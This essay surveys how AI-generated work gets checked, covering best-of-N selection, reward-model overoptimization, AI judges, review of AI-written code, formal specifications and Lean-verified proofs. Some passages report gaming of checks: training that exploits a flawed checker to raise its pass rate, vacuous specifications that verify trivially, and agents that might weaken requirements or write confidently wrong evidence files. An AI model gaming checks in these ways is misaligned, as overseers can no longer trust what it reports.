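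The best limit on attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, even if attempts cost nothing. In this example, if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one, and if it does ten times as much, the model isn't worth using. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they examined most closely. For some models, the quality of later passes fell slowly, so the best limit was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Much of the difference between strong and weak models also came from exercises with poor tests. These models are now old, and newer ones would get far more of these exercises right on the first attempt,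 but the same arithmetic applies to the harder work that people now give them.

### Choosing the best of many

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user takes the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple rule for how much this helps. Suppose true quality $G$ and the checker's score $P$ both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation $\rho$. Quality then splits into a part that the score reflects and a part $Z$ that is unrelated to it:

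$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z.$$

Choosing the candidate with the highest score gives no information about $Z$, so $Z$ still averages zero in that candidate. The candidate's expected quality is therefore $\rho\,E[\max P]$, which is $\rho$ times the expected highest score. A perfect checker has $\rho = 1$, so an imperfect checker achieves a fraction $\rho$ of a perfect checker's gain.

With 100 candidates, the best one is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect checker would find it, while a checker with a correlation of 0.5 would choose one that is on average 1.25 above the mean. Adding candidates makes up for a poor checker very slowly. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from 1,000 candidates gives an average gain of 1.62, which a perfect checker could achieve with about 12. When $N$ is very large, a checker with correlation $\rho$ needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates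 to match a perfect checker's choice from $N$. For $N = 12$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this formula gives more than 20,000, so it is far too pessimistic at this size, and Reddy M and Karmakar advise using the exact calculation instead.

The rule can also fail in either direction when quality and scores don't follow bell curves. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs and then score them without running them. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but the highest-scoring of 32 programs still achieved nearly three quarters of the value of a perfect choice. In an artificial programming task, a different checker had a correlation of 0.5, but its pick from 4,096 candidates achieved only 32% of the value of a perfect choice. The result depends on how well a checker ranks the candidates near the top, and the correlation across all candidates can be a poor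 guide to that.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that adding candidates can do harm in practice, though it never does in the bell-curve model. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of humans to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As they selected more strongly, the true score first rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

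They fitted a formula to the true score when choosing the best of $n$ answers:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally produce, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If the formula continues to hold, the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than randomly picked ones. The researchers developed the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

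Gao and colleagues explain the rise and fall with two problems. Random noise in the score causes some answers to be selected for lucky errors, but if the noise is like that in the bell-curve model, a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality starts to fall when selection reaches unusual answers that the reward model misjudges. For example, if longer answers were better in all the examples it learned from, the reward model may score length itself, and strong selection will then favor answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so more selection was possible before quality fell.

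More data helps too, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons used in training and $K$ is $d^2$ in Gao's notation. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, the limit stops rising unless there is more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments.

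Selecting from more candidates doesn't always reduce quality. In a small artificial programming task, Reddy M and Karmakar found that a crude learned checker's choices improved as the number of candidates rose to about 512, but were much worse at 2,048. In a richer task, a similar checker's choices merely stopped improving, and a stronger checker's choices were still improving at 4,096.

Training can exploit a checker's weaknesses more effectively than selection can, because it makes answers that pass more common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training drove the model's accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without that flaw in the checker. In another experiment, researchers reversed the checker's verdict on a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, against 76% with correct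 verdicts. The second checker was wrong far more often, but the model couldn't learn a reliable way to exploit its mistakes.

### Checking part of a long document

A reviewer who has time to check ten claims can examine a one-page summary thoroughly but only a small part of a long report. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, three of which are false, and the reviewer checks ten at random. The reviewer finds nothing wrong if all three false claims are among the 90 unchecked ones, which has probability

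$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\frac{88}{98} \approx 0.73.$$

If the report has 300 claims and still only three are false, the probability that the reviewer misses all three rises to 90%. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every false claim they check. If they wrongly accept 20% of the false claims they check, the probability for the shorter report rises from 73% to 78%.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, combine this calculation with Bayes' rule. They call the result the Predictive Value of Pass, the probability that a document is reliable given that it passed a partial check. If $p$ is the probability that the document was reliable before the check, and $q$ is the probability that an unreliable one passes, then

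$$\text{PVP} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

Suppose half of all reports contain no false claims and the other half contain three each. If ten randomly chosen claims pass a check, the probability that a 100-claim report is free of errors rises from 50% to only 58%, and for a 300-claim report to 53%. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check 52 of the 100 claims, or 156 of the 300. Reaching the same confidence in a longer report therefore requires checking roughly the same share of its claims, so the work grows with the report's length.

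Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents assembled from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. Half of the documents were entirely supported, and the rest each contained two unsupported claims. With five random checks, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the overall pass rate from 61% to 94% but lowered the Predictive Value of Pass from 82% to 53%. A second collection, FEVER, gave almost the same results. When the flawed documents instead had a fifth of their claims unsupported at every length, the value fell only to 76%. Because the checks used the existing labels and drew claims at random, the results mainly confirm the model's arithmetic. Real errors may cluster in one part of a document, and a good reviewer would look first at the claims most likely to be wrong.

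Which report is more reliable also depends on how the reader will use it. The 300-claim report has as many errors as the shorter one, but a smaller share of its claims are wrong, so it is better for looking up one random fact. A reader who needs every claim to be right, as in a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last, has good reason to prefer the shorter report.

### AI models as checkers

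Whether AI can take over the growing amount of checking depends partly on whether models are better at recognizing good work than at producing it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap. One model writes many answers to each question, and the same model or another one checks them. In the simplest version, the gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all the answers. The checker that raised confidence from 60% to 88% has a gap of 28 points. A gap of zero means that answers that pass are no more likely to be correct than answers in general.

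Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Their models wrote 128 answers to each question and scored each answer once. On mathematics problems, this relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model, at least with some ways of asking for a score. The smallest models usually had no gap. When one model checked another's work, the gap grew with the checker's size and shrank with the producer's.

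On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model got 41% right, and checking its own answers improved that by less than one point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't use it to check an answer. A task that is easy to check in theory can also be too hard for a particular model to check. Sudoku solutions should be much easier to check than to find, but on small puzzles only the largest models benefited from checking. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, while about 26% of the solutions it selected by checking were right. The next largest Qwen-2 model gained nothing from checking.

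*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the idea that models are better at checking work than producing it. It argued that models can produce work they don't understand, whereas people usually have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it well. West, Lu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, first at writing an answer and then at picking the right answer from several options. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. In another test, it wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

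These findings are compatible with a positive generation-verification gap, because they compare models with people, while Song and colleagues compare a model's filtered answers with its unfiltered ones. A model could be much worse than a person at spotting errors and still improve its own work by checking it. The models that West and colleagues tested are long out of date, but the harder options in their test still illustrate how much a checker's score depends on the wrong answers included, since GPT-4 would have looked like a perfect checker if all the mistakes had been obvious.

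In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it, and recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better. But when the researchers trained the models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer while still accepting both as correct, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. They found traces of it in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which were more likely to accept the wrong song for a position on a weekly music chart if that song had held the position a week earlier or later. A checker with this weakness would tend to accept outdated information.

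When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown a proposed score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If a proposed score is equally likely to be right or wrong, one that GPT 5.4 accepts has an 87% chance of being right. More reasoning effort didn't noticeably improve its overall accuracy at either task.

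This looks very different from the near-zero gap on trivia. The two groups used different models and questions, but the source of the wrong answers probably matters too. Song's models checked their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the scores. A model that misremembers a score is likely to accept the same wrong score when checking it, but less likely to accept one that somebody else made up. How well a model catches errors it didn't make may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can check its own work.

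AI models can also write checking programs instead of judging the work directly. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that 19 models wrote to check AI agents' work. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers rejected every deliberate attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of valid solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, AI models that judge work directly tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too much, though there are exceptions.

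Asking several AI models to check the same work helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If 60% of answers are right, a pass from the checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones justifies 88% confidence. A majority vote of three such checkers raises this to 93% if their mistakes are independent. But suppose a quarter of the wrong answers fool each checker 80% of the time, and the others never fool any. Each checker still accepts 20% of wrong answers, but the majority accepts 22%, and confidence after a pass falls to 87%. Iyengar shows that a majority vote makes passes less reliable whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Voting had this effect with real AI judges on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Gupta and Joshi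 cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

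## Checking AI-written software

Several AI judges may miss the same errors, but software developers can combine checks that work in different ways. They run tests, read each other's code, and sometimes use software to prove that a program meets a specification.

To check a function that should return the largest number in a list, a test might give it the list 5, 3, 7 and confirm that it returns 7, which shows that it works on that list. A human reviewer might notice that the project already has such a function, or that the new one is too convoluted to change safely later, but could easily miss that it crashes on an empty list. A proof can cover every possible list, but it only shows that the function meets the written specification, which may be wrong.

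### Code that passes its tests

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a reported problem that somebody has since fixed. As Epoch AI explains, a model gets the old code and a description of the problem, and writes a change to the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set already passes and should keep passing, so it can catch a change that breaks something else. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict and reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one specific change.

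METR (2026) investigated whether changes that pass these tests are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

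The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their rejections reflect personal taste or changing standards. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

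Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the reported problem even though they had passed tests meant to check that. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. The scores were still only about half as high when METR counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so the maintainers weren't just rejecting changes over small details.

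METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much more capable models have come out since, so the figure of one half is out of date. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was 4.1 points (with a standard error of 12.1) among models that were the best available at release.

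A newer benchmark from the AI company Cognition scores models on whether maintainers would merge their changes. According to a software vendor's blog post, Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. This score can't be compared with METR's result because the benchmark uses different tasks and the score covers only its hardest ones.

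### Programs with proofs

In formal verification, a program called a verifier does the checking, as similar software does for proofs in mathematics. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Ten AI agents had written this version and proved much of it correct in the language Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

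The blogger removed the proofs, so that they wouldn't deter the search for bugs, and gave the code to a Claude agent. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, although such errors have been common in ordinary compression software for decades. It found two bugs elsewhere. The unverified code that reads archive files crashed on a 156-byte file that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and that the proofs assume to be correct.

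A theorem about a program can also be true without covering what the program is for. The compression theorem would hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, and so compress nothing. The agents had proved other properties too, but many AI-written programs come with much weaker guarantees. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for a function that should return the largest number. The specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that always returns 0 meets it.

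Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval exercises. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs included no condition on what the result should be, so the verifier mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% contained a condition that referred to a separately defined specification, though more may have had a useful guarantee, since a program can also state a meaningful condition directly. The researchers then built a system that requires programs to refer to a separate specification. On two other benchmarks, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, probably because many specifications didn't correctly describe the task.

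AI can also write specifications, but it may copy the program's mistakes into them. If it derived a specification from the code of a trading tool that overstates profits, the specification could include the same error, and the verifier would confirm that the tool meets it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,403 short programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Three AI models wrote a specification for each program, using its code and a description of the task, without being told whether the program was right. The models produced a valid specification that matched the task for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. When a wrong program passed, the specification had copied the program's error more often than it had been too weak to expose it.

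By the researchers' counts, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 25% of the right programs and just under 4% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the probability that a program is right from 50% to 87%, while a failure would lower it only to 44%, because most right programs failed too. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini's specifications passed 15% of the right programs and 9% of the wrong ones, so a pass would raise the probability to only 61%. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures probably understate what the models can do.

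People get specifications wrong too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an incorrect one in libcrux, a formally verified cryptography library, although it was in a public dispute with the library's developer at the time. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether AI can write programs that meet given specifications, found in a small sample of successful answers that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

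### Human review when output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. The changes were also larger, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written. Some of the increase may have had other causes, and the researchers estimated that AI raised the number of changes between 1.5-fold and the full 2.09-fold.

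Across the company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
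| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Monperrus, who wants AI to take over code review, expects this kind of overload to end in rubber-stamping. The figures fit that prediction, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Reviewers didn't approve AI-written changes more readily than others. These changes received about 9% more human comments than changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

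The share of changes that reverted, or undid, an earlier one fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence that the code was as good as before. Somebody has to notice a problem before reverting the change that caused it, and reviewers who look less closely may notice less. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and some faults, such as code that is hard to maintain, may take years to cause trouble.

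Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects related to AI and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. AI can also help reviewers, and 79% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had used it to understand a change or guide their review. But the survey found no sign that this eliminated the problem of having too much to review.

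### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

If checking holds developers back, AI should increase how much code they write more than how much software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (packaged versions of a program) by 30%.

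Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage of software production needs both the output of the previous stage, $X$, and human work, $H$. If we measure everything relative to its level before AI and use the values that best fit their data on autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, a stage's output is

$$Y = \left(0.75\,X^{-3} + 0.25\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

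If the amount of human work stays the same ($H = 1$), even unlimited input raises a stage's output by only 59%. The next stage then gets at most 59% more input, so its output rises by less than that. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%. AI agents that edit code alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with some of the later stages.

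The human work in this model could be checking, but it could also be deciding what to build or preparing a product for sale. Formal review seems to explain only part of the losses, because most of the gain disappeared before a reviewer saw anything. With the same agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but submitted only 1.65 times as many changes for review. They may have spent a lot of time checking the AI's code before they submitted it, but the study didn't measure how they spent their time.

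The pattern may also arise because AI uses more lines of code to do the same thing. Demirer and colleagues reply that it also appears with autocomplete, where a developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. This doesn't fully rule out wordiness, because a developer can accept a wordy suggestion, but wordiness wouldn't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Projects might also put more changes into each release, or release the extra work after the study's 30 weeks of follow-up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of submitted changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The shortage of reviewers there mainly made reviews less thorough and merging slower, and blocked relatively little code.

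The extra software also doesn't seem to attract more users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data are consistent with both explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use. Checking probably accounts for some of the gap between code and finished software, but nobody has measured how much.

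### Measuring developers' speed

A trial that times whole tasks avoids some of these problems, because the time includes any checking developers do themselves. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. According to Dubach's summary, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

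In August 2025, METR started a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. A cut in pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. The timing became unreliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an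 agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much. METR is considering other designs, including shorter, more intensive trials and fixed tasks.

The amount of code is easier to count, but using it to measure productivity requires an assumption about quality. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the inference, and checking the assumption would require assessing a great deal of code.

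### Evidence files

Some requirements are too vague for a test or a proof. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Niko Matsakis, a programmer at Amazon, gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. "Prominent" has no obvious mathematical definition. Other requirements could be specified formally, but proving that a program meets them might cost more than the mistakes the proof would prevent.

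Matsakis suggests having an AI agent judge whether the program meets such a requirement and record its reasoning in an evidence file. The file also lists the inputs the agent relied on, such as the function that displays the warning and its tests. Whenever somebody changes the program, an automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the listed inputs still match the code. If the function has changed, the check fails and an agent has to reconsider the judgment.

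Matsakis's experimental tool, Habeas Codicem, also prevents an agent from leaving out functions that developers have marked as part of a requirement, which the evidence file must include. The tool instructs agents to ask a human before editing a requirement, since an agent could otherwise weaken the requirement to make its task easier.

The automatic check cannot assess the reasoning. If an agent overlooks one of the forms and writes a confident explanation of why every form has a prominent warning, the file will pass. Matsakis therefore proposes that other agents reread old evidence files even when the code hasn't changed. As models improve, they should find things that earlier agents missed, and the program should get closer to what its developers asked for. This works only if the later agents correct more mistakes than they introduce and don't overlook the same things as the earlier ones.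 Matsakis offers examples but no measurements of how often that happens. There is some evidence, however, that informal reasoning can be a useful check. On their contest programs, Wang and colleagues found that having an AI model reason through the code in ordinary language was a better way to tell right programs from wrong ones than using AI-written formal specifications.

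## Checking AI-generated science and mathematics

A formal specification of a program is only a stand-in for what its users need. In mathematics, the formal statement can be exactly what people want to know, which makes proofs the best case for checking AI-generated work. Mathematicians disagree about which problems are interesting but, as the mathematician Terence Tao points out in *Math 2.0* (2026), they largely agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof. Few other fields have that kind of consensus.

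### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean is the most popular of the many proof checkers among mathematicians.

Lean treats a statement as a description and a proof as an object that fits it. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying this function to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and a small program called the kernel confirms that the function takes proofs of A and that its input is one. Long proofs contain enormous numbers of these steps, and the kernel checks each one.

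The proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found. An AI model can make thousands of failed attempts and end up with a proof too complicated for any mathematician to follow, but the kernel will reject it if a single step is invalid. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, the logical rules it applies and the formal statement of the theorem, but not the AI that found the proof.

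Lean's rules are probably the reader's smallest concern. Hales cites a 1997 result that mathematicians can translate ordinary set theory into rules like Lean's, and can translate a version of those rules back into set theory if they add some axioms about very large sets. The kernel is a bigger concern because it is software, and a soundness bug could let it accept a proof of something false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean, that Lean has had such a bug. A second checker gives some protection. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that users can export a proof and check it independently. A false proof would then have to get past both programs, which is unlikely if different people wrote them.

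Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, took around 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI began formalizing published proofs on a large scale. Hales gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Such proofs can be very wordy. Pruning cut an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

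### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The largest formal proof so far concerns groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem classifies them into 18 families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Much of the difficulty is in proving that this list is complete. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

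In October 2026, the AI company Axiom Math released a complete version that Lean had checked. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or about 1.8 million a day. The people who formalized the Kepler conjecture averaged around 25,000 lines per work-year.

The translation exposed mistakes in the published proof. Axiom describes most of them as minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries, and theorems missing a necessary condition. But 34 deviations from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification uses. Huxiu's Chinese news article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a 1986 proof by the mathematician John Walter relied on a false closure claim, roughly that certain operations never lead outside a given collection of groups.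 The group $\mathrm{PSL}_2(49)$ is a counterexample. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Lyons and Solomon, and closed the gap by proving a new theorem that builds on Solomon's 1976 work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that its proof follows the original but takes another route around this flaw.

The theorem was right, but one of the arguments for it had been wrong for forty years. A human reader can accept a plausible step without working it out, but in Lean somebody has to supply the details. That is impossible for a false step, so the work gets stuck exactly where the error is.

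### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof proves the formal statement, but that statement may not express what its author meant. Buzzard shows how easily this can happen. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts the statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

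That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A true statement with too little content is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, recommend asking whether anything satisfies a theorem's conditions. For example, "Every even prime greater than two is a perfect square" is true and easy to prove, because no even prime is greater than two.

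A formal proof that comes with a paper may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who didn't look further would have wrongly concluded that the code proved the conjecture. Buzzard says that nobody has systematically done the remaining checks on these papers, though he has no reason to think they would fail.

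The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is itself long. Some of the sporadic groups take a lot of work to define, and most of them aren't yet in Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the meaning of Axiom's theorem. That is far less to read than 15,000 pages or 43 million lines, but checking them takes someone who knows both Lean and group theory, and Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

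Buzzard considers Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups the best evidence that the theorem's formal statement is correct. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But if the list contained something extra that wasn't a simple group, "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true and provable. A proof would rule out that error only if the formal statement also said that everything on the list is simple.

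Running a check can also take more computing power than the checker has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check that is open to anyone may still be feasible only for people who have a large computer or can borrow one from the company whose work they are checking.

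Lean also cannot show whether a theorem is worth proving or help anyone understand it. Tao argues that solving open problems was always a proxy for more valuable goals. It was a good proxy while proofs were scarce, because somebody who solved an old problem had usually learned something that other mathematicians could learn too. A machine-written proof may settle the problem without teaching anybody anything, and Tao thinks that pursuing solutions for their own sake now harms mathematics. The classification is a mild case because human papers already explain its main ideas, but for a new theorem, the AI's proof may be the only explanation.

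### Science without a proof checker

A proof kernel can't confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure, because the claim doesn't follow from axioms. Whoever checks it has to judge it from data, methods and assumptions. Ma distinguishes the validity of a scientific result from its novelty and significance. Reviewers can often form a first impression of novelty and significance from an abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. Checking validity usually takes much more work, and it is the part that Lean automates in mathematics.

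AI systems can already produce something that looks like a finished paper with very little human help. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote papers for about \$15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Such papers can have many flaws that aren't visible in the text. The code may run but implement a different algorithm from the one the paper describes, and a fluently written claim may have no support. Acceptance by reviewers is only weak evidence that a paper is free of these flaws. Ma mentions a fully automated system whose paper scored above the average acceptance threshold for a conference workshop, and a study that attributed 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference to AI.

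Research ideas are even harder to judge, because their value depends on work that nobody has done yet. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, to write research proposals or review them blind. The reviewers rated an AI model's ideas as more novel than the experts', though slightly less feasible.

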